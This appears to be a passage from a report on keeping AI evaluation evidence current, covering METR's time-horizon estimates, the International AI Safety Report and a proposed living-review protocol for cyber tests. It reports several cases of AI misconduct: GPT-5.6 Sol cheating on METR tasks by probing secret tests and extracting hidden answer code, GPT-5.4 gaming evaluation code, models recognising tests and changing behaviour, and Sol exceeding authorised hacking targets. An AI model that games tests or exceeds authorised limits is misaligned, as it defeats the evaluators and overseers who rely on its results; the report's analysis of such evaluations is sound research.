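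Some old numbers also remained online without being labelled as old. In early September 2026 the page's FAQ still gave GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes, close to the version 1.0 figure, though version 1.1 had raised it to more than three and a half hours. The original paper also exists in several texts. The later *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which adds "Software" to the title, gives o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. Someone citing METR for o3 could therefore correctly write 94, 110 or 121 minutes, and a reader would need the version and date to know why.

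### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program applied a penalty that grew with β² when it fitted a curve to a model's results, so it favoured flatter curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty on purpose, to stop a curve from following random noise, but METR described this one as a mistake.

A small change in the slope, β, can greatly change a strong model's estimated 50% horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and has few results on very long ones. Its 50% horizon is about 10 hours with a β of 0.6 and about 12.4 hours with a β of 0.55, even though the model has completed no more tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of most earlier models by less. It generally raised the 80% horizons.

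METR announced the correction in a thread on the social network X and in one line of the log. In the log, it wrote that a mistake had affected its measurements but didn't give the size of the effect. Later that month it published a full explanation, with a chart comparing the old and new estimates for every model. METR disclosed the mistake promptly and openly, but it kept the label "1.1" for the corrected estimates, so the label now covers two sets of numbers. The January announcement has the uncorrected set. METR could have avoided the ambiguity by calling the corrected set 1.1.1.

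### Why the trend is firmer than any one estimate

The correction led METR to test how far other reasonable choices would move the result for Opus 4.6, then its highest-scoring model.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Pretending it passed every task under 15 minutes | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
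| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because better performance produces a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the program flattened the whole curve to account for those failures. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

The drop on private tasks could mean that the model had seen the public ones in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. A few public tasks on improving machine-learning code accounted for nearly all the difference, and Opus 4.6 is good at such work generally. METR therefore attributed the drop to the influence a few tasks can have on the result.

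All these figures just about fit within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra (2026) gives for the model in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval is wide mainly because it allows for a different choice of tasks. It doesn't allow for errors in the human times, which can be large. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates fall within a factor of four.

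ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting them increases the estimated task lengths and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that changes every model's horizon by the same proportion doesn't affect the growth rate between models.

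The trend is less robust to a change of tasks. With the tasks in version 1.1, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was about a fifth shorter. Equal growth in the time horizon also may not mean equal growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

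### Claude Mythos Preview and the shortage of long tasks

Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14 in version 1.0. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to the end of February, already calls the new set "nearly saturated".

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and none took longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval exceeds the length of any task in the test.

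Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model with an even chance at each will solve between one and four of them 94% of the time, so its score could easily be anything from 20% to 80%. Repeating the attempts helps less than one might expect. On tasks of around two hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. METR needed new tasks more than new attempts to narrow the interval.

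When METR published the Mythos figure, it added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This is close to a stopping rule for a single number, except that METR wrote it after a model had already reached the limit. Evaluators could announce such a limit when they release a test, because they already know how many long tasks it contains.

A month later, METR did not attempt a full measurement of the next model, Claude Mythos 5. According to its June summary (METR, 2026), it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not set a bound. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

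### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The next difficulty was scoring. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

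The estimate depends almost entirely on what to do with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

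Each treatment has a problem. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh. Excluding them would be fair if Sol cheated at random, but it may have cheated mostly where honest work was going badly, in which case the remaining attempts would overstate its ability. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for finding an answer key, a skill that evaluators should worry about but that these tasks weren't meant to measure.

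Trial statisticians have a similar problem with patients who stop taking a drug or switch to the other treatment. They choose the main analysis in the protocol and report the alternatives as checks. METR similarly had a usual rule and published all three results, but it declined to endorse the result from that rule. I think this was right. Under the usual rule alone, Sol would have appeared slightly weaker than Opus 4.6, a model four months older, largely because Sol cheated so much.

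The problem had appeared on a smaller scale that spring. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4's horizon was 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with its exploits allowed. The choice of rule changed that estimate by a factor of 2.3 and Sol's by a factor of more than 20.

METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to make a quick judgement, but counting Sol as further evidence for the trend would be circular, because METR used the trend to assess Sol. The same caution applies to Mythos 5.

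OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR says that they checked only for confidential information and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information.

In early September, the latest entry in the log on METR's page was still dated 8 May. The page listed three recent models without a time horizon (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) and carried a warning not to treat its estimates as a complete record, but it omitted Sol. Readers had to find the separate June report to learn that METR had tested Sol and why it had no reliable figure. One line in the log would have given them this information, much like the monthly notices that Cochrane asked its authors for but rarely received.

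### What METR has published since

In the autumn METR relied more on other kinds of evidence. Its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, four days after its assessment of research speed at Anthropic. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

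METR dated these observations to 23 September and referred readers to the assessment for its broader and more recent view. It also explained that the assessment calls the same model snapshot "Model 3 Early". Without that explanation, a reviewer could have counted the model twice.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) brought back the time-horizon plot on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse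 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but less accurately. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on one task is expensive, and even in version 1.1 METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The new tasks' lengths are also estimates, according to Newsroom America. The same article says the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven. Four months is close to version 1.1's estimate for models since 2023, so at least one news report had confused the two versions within a year.

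*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study METR published on 30 November, used a method that needs no estimate of human time. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design is much closer to a drug trial than the time-horizon tests are, but the study covered only one task. A speed-up also can't be converted into a time horizon, so METR would have to keep such results as a separate series.

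## The International AI Safety Report and other attempts to keep AI evidence current

METR's time horizons come from one organisation's tests, mostly of one kind of work. A government that wants to know how dangerous today's models are also needs results on biology, manipulation and cybersecurity, so somebody has to review the system cards, institute reports and preprints as a whole. The International AI Safety Report is the largest project of this kind. Thirty countries agreed on it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the UK commissioned it. Its writers have updated it several times, but its procedures include few of the rules that a systematic review requires.

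### Who writes the report and how they choose evidence

The report's chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies comments on drafts. Members who still disagree with the final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

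The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 100 contributing experts. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes a writing team of more than 30 and several rounds of review. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. WHO kept people with financial conflicts of interest off its COVID-19 guideline panel, whereas these companies read a draft assessment of their own products. The companies had no vote on the report, and they can correct mistakes about models that few outsiders have examined. But a reader would want to know which of their comments changed the text.

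Under the procedures, the writers should consider scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence, acknowledge its limitations and cite "only high-quality sources". The sources need not be peer-reviewed, because the field moves quickly. The procedures don't define "high-quality", describe how to search for evidence or give criteria for excluding studies. They cover how to settle a dispute within the panel, but not what to do if a cited result turns out to be wrong.

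The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, according to its introduction. Apart from this cut-off date, the introduction's account of how the team worked is about who reviewed the drafts, so a reader can't tell whether the writers rejected a missing study or never saw it. Having so many reviewers is a partial substitute for a systematic search, since a specialist would notice if a major paper were missing. Specialists are less likely to notice if the missing paper is a small study that found nothing, and systematic searches are meant to catch such studies.

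There is a reasonable case for working this way. The report covers everything from online scams to the labour market, and Heron's team needed volunteers to screen the records for even one narrow COVID-19 question. A full systematic review of every chapter might never be finished. The second edition came out about nine weeks after its cut-off date, much faster than most of Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews.

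### What prompted each edition

| Date | Document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | First synthesis, presented at the Seoul summit |
| 29 January 2025 | First edition | Abilities, risks and ways to reduce them, presented at the Paris summit in February |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | New evidence on abilities and risks |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Safeguards and risk management |
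| 3 February 2026 | Second edition | Full revision with a narrower scope, for the summit in India |

The full editions are timed to international summits. This works as a fixed-interval trigger for updates and means ministers are paying attention when a new edition arrives, but summit dates are set without regard to the state of the evidence.

The team behind the International AI Safety Report introduced Key Updates because the field was changing too fast for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, points above all to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. These models were a recent development in January 2025 and were in everyday use by October.

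The first update still took 259 days to appear. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed 41 days later and covered a different subject, what developers and governments were doing about the risks. Together, the two updates therefore cover roughly the same topics as the first edition. Like most of the updates Kahale's team found in medicine, they are partial, and readers had to combine them with the January text themselves.

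The series seems to have paused since then. The *Second key update* (2025) page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, last revised in June 2026, lists only two updates since January 2025, and there was no sign of a third edition by early December 2026. The latest edition therefore predates METR's March correction, the tests in which Claude models broke into real systems, and every model released this year.

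Some wording in the International AI Safety Report could mislead later readers. On the risk of AI systems operating outside anyone's control, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". A reader in December 2026 may take "current" to mean that month's models, when the report was describing those of late 2025. Bengio and colleagues may still hold the same view, but readers have no way to check. Readers of Cochrane reviews had the same problem, even when the reviewers believed their conclusions still stood, as many did.

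### How readers can tell the editions apart

The editions of the International AI Safety Report are clearly dated, with the year in each title. This is better than *The BMJ* citing all five versions of its drug review as 2020. The second edition also lists key developments since the first, and each of its sections has a passage on what is new. Few of the medical reviews described their changes as thoroughly.

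A less obvious problem is that the second edition, with its narrower scope, replaces only part of the first. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues openly explain that the second leaves these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, partly because a United Nations panel was going to cover the wider effects. Anyone who wants the project's latest assessment of privacy therefore has to go back to the first edition, from January 2025.

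The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the original web page for the first edition, now has a notice that the government has withdrawn the publication. The notice means only that the report has moved to its own website, but it may put readers off, since in a medical journal a withdrawal is a warning not to trust the results. The page's change log has two entries, one for first publication and one for translations of the summary.

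PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) is a corrected version of the project's press release, reissued after two days with a notice of the change at the top and details at the end. The same format would suit corrections to the report itself.

### How a claim about testing changed in four months

In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote in their article on the first Key Update that some models could recognise when they were being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. They added that the real-world implications "remain unclear" and that this awareness "may challenge" people's ability to oversee the models.

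Bengio and colleagues strengthened the claim in the second edition, in February 2026, writing that it had "become more common" for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They concluded that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment", and put this under a heading about reliable pre-release testing having become harder.

The list of key developments cites no studies for the change. "More common" could mean that a larger share of models recognise tests, or that more evaluators had started looking. Running the same check on older and newer models would be necessary to distinguish the two. In a Cochrane review, such a change would usually come with a new certainty rating and a reason for it, so readers could see whether the evidence had changed or only the emphasis.

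METR's later trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol supports the stronger wording, at least on loopholes.

The second edition also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be. Tests often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness, because real work is messier. But if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, the same tests would understate its danger. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a reader can't correct for them by adjusting every score the same way.

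In a second claim, the length of task that AI can complete appears to fall from "over two hours" for the best systems in the October article to "about half an hour" in the February edition. Different success rates probably explain the drop. The October figure was for tasks that a model completes half the time, while the February figure was for tasks it completes "reliably", which may mean 80% of the time. The gap between these measures can be very large, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6.

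Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the second edition, so the half-hour figure was out of date almost immediately. If the figure came from METR, as seems likely, it also predates version 1.1 of the estimates and the March correction. The effect on this figure may have been small, but a living review would need a rule for finding and updating every number that a correction affects.

### A government institute's pooled results

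The UK AI Security Institute, which provides part of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, has also published a synthesis of its own tests, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It draws on evaluations that began in November 2023. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) dates the report to 18 December 2025 and describes aggregated results from more than 30 models.

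An institute that runs all the tests itself knows which scaffold it used, how many attempts it allowed and when it changed either, while anyone pooling company reports has to guess at much of this. The nearest equivalent to such an institute in medicine is a research group that holds the individual participant data for all its trials.

The disadvantage is that outsiders depend on the UK AI Security Institute's choices. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Aggregated figures are enough to show a minister the overall trend, but a reviewer would need each model's score on each test and a list of the tests the institute left out. The Trends Report also covers only the institute's own work, so it can't be a systematic review, which has to search for all relevant work.

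A second edition does not seem to have followed. The UK AI Security Institute has continued to publish individual studies, including two on 26 October 2026. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. The two are closely related, because restricting access to a tool does little good if an agent can rebuild it, but readers have to make that connection themselves until someone writes the next synthesis.

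### Two catalogues that describe themselves as living

SafetyPrompts.com is a catalogue of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models. Most are collections of prompts, such as dangerous requests that a model should refuse. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger et al., 2024) reviewed 102 of these datasets in its first version, in April 2024, and 144 in its second, in January 2025.

The authors' promise to update the website continuously weakened over the same period. In the first version they committed to doing so, and in the second they said they planned to. Neither wording sets a deadline, so readers can't tell when the catalogue is overdue.

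The SafetyPrompts catalogue would still save a review team a lot of searching. SafetyPrompts also reports that developers used only a small fraction of the available datasets when they released models, and that few datasets were in languages other than English. A reviewer could use these findings to spot gaps in a system card. However, the catalogue lists tests without giving individual models' scores.

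The MIT AI Risk Repository collects descriptions of risks from existing frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, call it a "living database" and count 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Its versions are easy to follow because the team numbers them and announces what is new. *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025) reports that Version 4, of 4 December 2025, added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories.

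The count rises whenever somebody publishes a new framework, whether or not AI has become more dangerous. A review team can therefore use the repository to see which questions people are asking, but it contains no evidence on whether a given model can do the things described.

In *Repository Updates* (2024), the MIT AI Risk Repository team promised to add new frameworks "regularly". The site's index lists further updates in April and December 2025, and the December update is the newest version of the repository it lists. The team is clearly still active, since it updated a separate project on AI governance documents in April 2026. But if the repository has no newer version, the living database is now a year old.

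### A systematic review that did not pool its results

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how evaluations of language models fail to establish safety, is much closer to the medical model. It followed PRISMA's reporting principles and set its inclusion criteria in advance. It considered works in English from 1 January 2018 to 14 June 2026 that addressed at least one of eight subjects. After screening titles and abstracts, the reviewers read every remaining work at source or in full.

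The review does not combine the results statistically, because the studies differed too much in their tests, threat models (assumptions about who might cause harm and how), scoring and other respects. It is labelled a "systematic narrative review", meaning it summarises the findings in words.

This was probably the right decision, and a figure from the second Key Update shows why. Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is then:

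1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Setting this to 0.5 gives a p of about 0.067. With the same safeguards, a developer that allowed one attempt would report a success rate of 7%, and one that allowed ten would report 50%. Averaging the two would give about 28%, which is not the success rate in either test.

A reviewer who knew the number of attempts could convert one figure into the other only roughly, because real attackers learn from their failures. Differences in scoring are harder to correct for. Evaluators often use another AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and two judge models may score the same answer differently. A reviewer can't adjust for that unless someone runs both judge models on the same transcripts.

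*EvalSafetyGap* could be kept up to date as a narrative review, because a living systematic review doesn't have to pool results. A team could add new studies every month and state whether they changed any conclusion. The obstacle is the review's fixed end date. It closed more than six weeks before Anthropic disclosed the first of the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Those incidents bear directly on whether evaluations are safe to run.

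Its protocol and search records are also available only from the corresponding author "on reasonable request". Such requests often go unanswered, as Weibel's team found with COVID-19 trials. Posting the files publicly would let another group take over the search if the authors moved on.

None of these projects meets the definition of a living systematic review of AI safety evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* uses systematic methods but is not continually updated, and the International AI Safety Report has been updated but its procedures include no published search strategy. A single query on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, also found no such review. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the query covered only one server and a team might be doing this work without using the word "living".

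## How the cases compare, and a protocol for a living review of cyber evaluations

A team planning a living systematic review of AI safety evaluations could learn from eight earlier efforts, five in medicine and three in AI.

| Case | What prompted an update | Version record | Withdrawn or corrected evidence | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane's 25 COVID-19 reviews | A change in conclusions or a fixed interval, but teams rarely kept to it | Numbered versions; most monthly notices missing | Cochrane told authors to plan for retractions | Five had left living mode by June 2023; others lapsed |
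| *The BMJ*'s drug review and WHO's guideline | WHO committee's judgement, after new trials, public interest or changes in the virus | Numbered updates at one address; a date for each drug's advice | WHO reversed advice that new variants had made obsolete | Two-year limit for the review; guideline continued on WHO's site |
| LIVING Project | Steering committee's judgement, after weekly searches | Two editions, published as separate articles | Larger analyses replaced early estimates | No stopping rule in its living methods |
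| COVID-NMA | Weekly schedule, later every two weeks | Database saved at each update; website showed current results only | Team removed retracted trials and followed preprints into journals | Closed in August 2023 without a rule set in advance |
| Ivermectin reviews | Withdrawal of a trial | Retraction and replacement article (Hill); numbered versions (Cochrane) | Hill's team reanalysed its data; Cochrane put doubtful trials on hold | No common rule |
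| Developers' system cards | Release of a model | Dated documents, some with a list of corrections | Corrections don't reach other cards that rely on the result | No stated end; the next model gets its own card |
| METR's time horizons | New models, new tasks and a statistical mistake | Version numbers and a log, but one label covers two sets of numbers | METR recalculated its estimates and explained why | No end date; a warning about values above 16 hours |
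| International AI Safety Report | International summits, with two updates in between | Dated editions with lists of changes | No procedure for a cited result that proves wrong | No end date; apparently no update since February 2026 |

These projects added new results more reliably than they dealt with flawed old ones. COVID-NMA routinely checked its trials against a public list of retractions, but Hill's team and the Italian reviewers learned about the problems with the Egyptian ivermectin trial from other people, after finishing their reviews.

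Most of the projects also handled their endings badly. Unlike *The BMJ*'s review, which gave an end date from early on, many Cochrane reviews left readers to guess whether anyone was still working on them, as did METR's log in the summer of 2026.

### Where AI evaluations differ from drug trials

Unlike a drug, an AI model may have a successor within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced its successor that November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

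Cyber tests also become too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber test. OpenAI then described the model's successor as "another significant jump in cyber capabilities" (quoted on the forum LessWrong by ptd, 2026, in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*). ExploitBench could not have measured that jump, because no model can score above 100%.

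A few companies dominate the evidence. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database of AI test results in which five companies account for 23 of the 24 systems that appear most often. Reuel and colleagues found that for most models and tests, only one party has reported a score, so a reviewer has nothing to compare it with.

AI evaluation has no formal retraction system either. When a journal retracts a trial, it publishes a notice, which reviewers can find through Retraction Watch. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics for GPT-6 Astra after the launch. A reviewer who had copied the original figures would have learned of the change only by revisiting the page or reading the news.

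### How quickly ARC-AGI-3 wore out

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but it is a good example of how fast scores can change and why, because ARC Prize has published results with two different scaffolds.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
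|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times the standard score |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes alone tripled OpenAI's scores in July. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

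The scaffold affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The model scored 96.7% with the adapted scaffold and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the standard scaffold. Its best run with the adapted scaffold also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for its best run with the standard one.

Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin points out that these scores came from different scaffolds. With the same scaffold, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

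The standard scaffold is better for comparing models, while the adapted one gives a better idea of what a determined user could achieve. For a hacking test, a reviewer would want both scores, since attackers can choose their own tools. Between September and November, the adapted score rose by 0.1 points and the standard score by 7.6, so recording only the adapted score would have hidden most of the autumn's progress.

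The whole sequence took about eight months, less than Cochrane's median gap between updates of a COVID-19 review.

### A protocol for one question

The protocol below is this report's proposal, and no team has tried it. Its only question is how well the most capable public models perform in cyber-attack capability tests run by developers and government institutes.

| Part of the protocol | Rule |
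|---|---|
| Models | Public models within ten points of the leader on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, for as long as their developers offer them |
| Reports | Developers' system cards, launch pages and risk reports; publications by government institutes |
| Tests | The model has to find or exploit security weaknesses, or attack a simulated network |
| Search | Software checks about 40 source pages for changes every day; two people screen new records every month |
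| Extraction | Two people work independently and then settle their differences |
| Notice to readers | Every month, with the date of the latest search, even if it found nothing |

The ten-point rule stops the team from choosing models after seeing their cyber scores. According to ptd, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.6 on the index in November, GPT-6.2 Astra 62.1 and GPT-6.2 Sol 57.3, so all three would have qualified.

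If Anthropic publishes a hacking score only for Claude Mythos, the restricted version of Fable with weaker safeguards, the team should list that score under Fable and mark it "restricted version". Leaving it out would hide the best available evidence on what the public model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

Tests of tendencies belong in a separate list. For example, OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The result is important, but it concerns how the models behave more than how well they can hack.

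Some eligible reports will fill only part of a row. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It generally ran each task ten times per model, which is more than many system cards disclose, but it chose not to compare named models. The team could enter the result under "leading models up to October 2025" and ask the institute for the models' names.

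The search should be broader than the table. Heron and colleagues note that a team can narrow the scope of a living review later without changing its search, but can't widen it. The team should therefore collect all cyber evaluations, including tests of defensive skills, and extract data only from those that answer the review's question.

### What to record about each result

The team can record results in the format that Batzner and colleagues developed with comments from about 150 researchers and others in the field. Each test run gets a file with a unique identifier and sections on who ran the test, the model, the settings and the results. A second, optional file holds the model's answer to each question. Converters translate the output of common testing software, including the UK institute's Inspect package, into this format.

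By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, but many fields were blank. On average across the 31 source formats, 23% of records included the temperature setting and 30% included the number of samples used to estimate uncertainty. A common format makes these gaps visible, but it can't supply information that evaluators never published.

For cyber tests, the team should add these fields:

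- which safeguards were on
- what network access the model had, and how the evaluators confirmed it
- how many attempts the model got at each task, and whether one success was enough
- how many attempts involved cheating, and how the evaluators scored them
- who could edit or redact the report before publication
- the date of any plan written before the test
- an archived copy of the source page

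A reviewer can use an archived copy to prove what a developer's page contained on a given day. For journal articles, the publisher normally keeps that record.

### When to publish a new version

| Event | Deadline | Version number |
|---|---|---|
| First cyber result for an eligible model | 30 days | Minor |
| New version of a test | 30 days | Major |
| Correction or withdrawal of an included result | 7 days | Minor |
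| Conflicting result from an outside evaluator | 14 days | Minor |
| None of these | Monthly notice | No change |

A minor update takes the review from version 1.3 to 1.4, and a major one takes it to 2.0. An update is major if it changes one of the review's main conclusions or any of its methods. Treating every change of method as major would prevent a repeat of *The BMJ*'s unannounced change of statistical model. The team should give each set of results its own version number, unlike METR, which used version 1.1 for two sets.

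"Conflicting" needs a definition, or the team will decide case by case. Reuel and colleagues flag scores that differ by more than 5%, but that threshold is too sensitive for small tests. Suppose two evaluators each run the same 100 tasks once, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task. More than 40% of the time, their scores would differ by over five percentage points through luck alone. A better rule is to divide the difference between the scores by its standard error and investigate if the result exceeds 2. In this example the standard error is about 7 points, so the team would investigate a gap of more than 14 points.

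Results from evaluators such as METR don't get their own rows because these evaluators are neither developers nor government bodies, but the results can still show that a developer's figure needs checking. When they do, the developer's row should carry a note with the outside score until the team can explain the discrepancy.

The review can't stop because the evidence is conclusive, since the next model will reopen the question. It should leave living mode under any of these conditions:

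- No developer or institute has published an eligible result for six months.
- Every test in the table has been saturated for six months and nobody has published a harder one.
- The money for the work has run out.

In each case, the team posts a final notice explaining why the review closed. If it closed for lack of useful results, the team would reopen it when a new test or model came out.

Teams that disband rarely post a final notice, so the website should not rely on one. If 60 days pass without a monthly notice, the page should automatically display "No longer maintained" and the date of the last search. This rule would have flagged most of Cochrane's "zombie" reviews within two months.

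### Five labels

| Label | When the team applies it | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | The publisher has changed the number or its description | The new value counts; the old one stays visible with the date and reason |
| Withdrawn | The publisher no longer stands by the result and has given no replacement | It stays visible but supports no conclusion |
| Superseded | The result is still accurate, but a newer model or test version has taken its place | It moves to the history, where users of the old model can find it |
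| Saturated | The best models solve at least 95% of the tasks | It counts as a minimum and can't rank the leading models |
| Unverifiable | The report omits something a reader needs to interpret or check the result | It stays, with a list of what is missing, but can't support a main conclusion alone |

A result can carry several labels. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench would carry the label "saturated", and would also carry "unverifiable" if OpenAI had not reported the number of attempts.

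The difference between "withdrawn" and "superseded" matters most. On these definitions, the sotrovimab trials count as superseded and the Elgazzar trial as withdrawn. The UK government's "withdrawn" notice on the first International AI Safety Report fits neither label, because the report had only moved to a new web address.

Batzner and colleagues propose a similar system for their database. Nobody may alter a record once it is entered. A correction becomes a new record linked to the old one, and a faulty record stays in place with a "retracted" flag and a reason. This approach is sound, and the protocol adopts the rule against deletion. But they mark a record with a typing error as "superseded", which a reader would expect to mean an accurate result on an older model. The procedure also remains untested, because they had had no disputes when they wrote it.

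### One correction from start to finish

Suppose an invented company, Northgate, reports that its model N-4 solved 66 of the 120 tasks in a hacking test, with one attempt at each. Version 1.3 of the review lists the score as 55%. Six weeks later, Northgate adds to its system card that in 20 of the tasks, the model could read a file containing the answers. N-4 had solved 18 of those 20, so without them its score is 48 out of 100.

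The software that checks source pages finds the new line the next day. Two people confirm the arithmetic and look for other results from the same test. They find one from a government institute and ask whether its copy of the test had the same fault. Version 1.4 goes online within the week.

| What readers see | Version 1.3 | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| N-4's score | 66 of 120: 55% (46% to 64%) | 48 of 100: 48% (38% to 58%); previously 55% |
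| Label | None | Corrected 20 April 2027: answers were readable in 20 tasks, now excluded |
| Institute's result on the same test | No note | Note: team has asked whether the fault affected this result |
| Main conclusion | The best public model solves about half of the tasks | Unchanged |

Version 1.3 keeps its own address, with a banner linking to the correction, so anyone who follows an old citation for the 55% can see why the figure changed.

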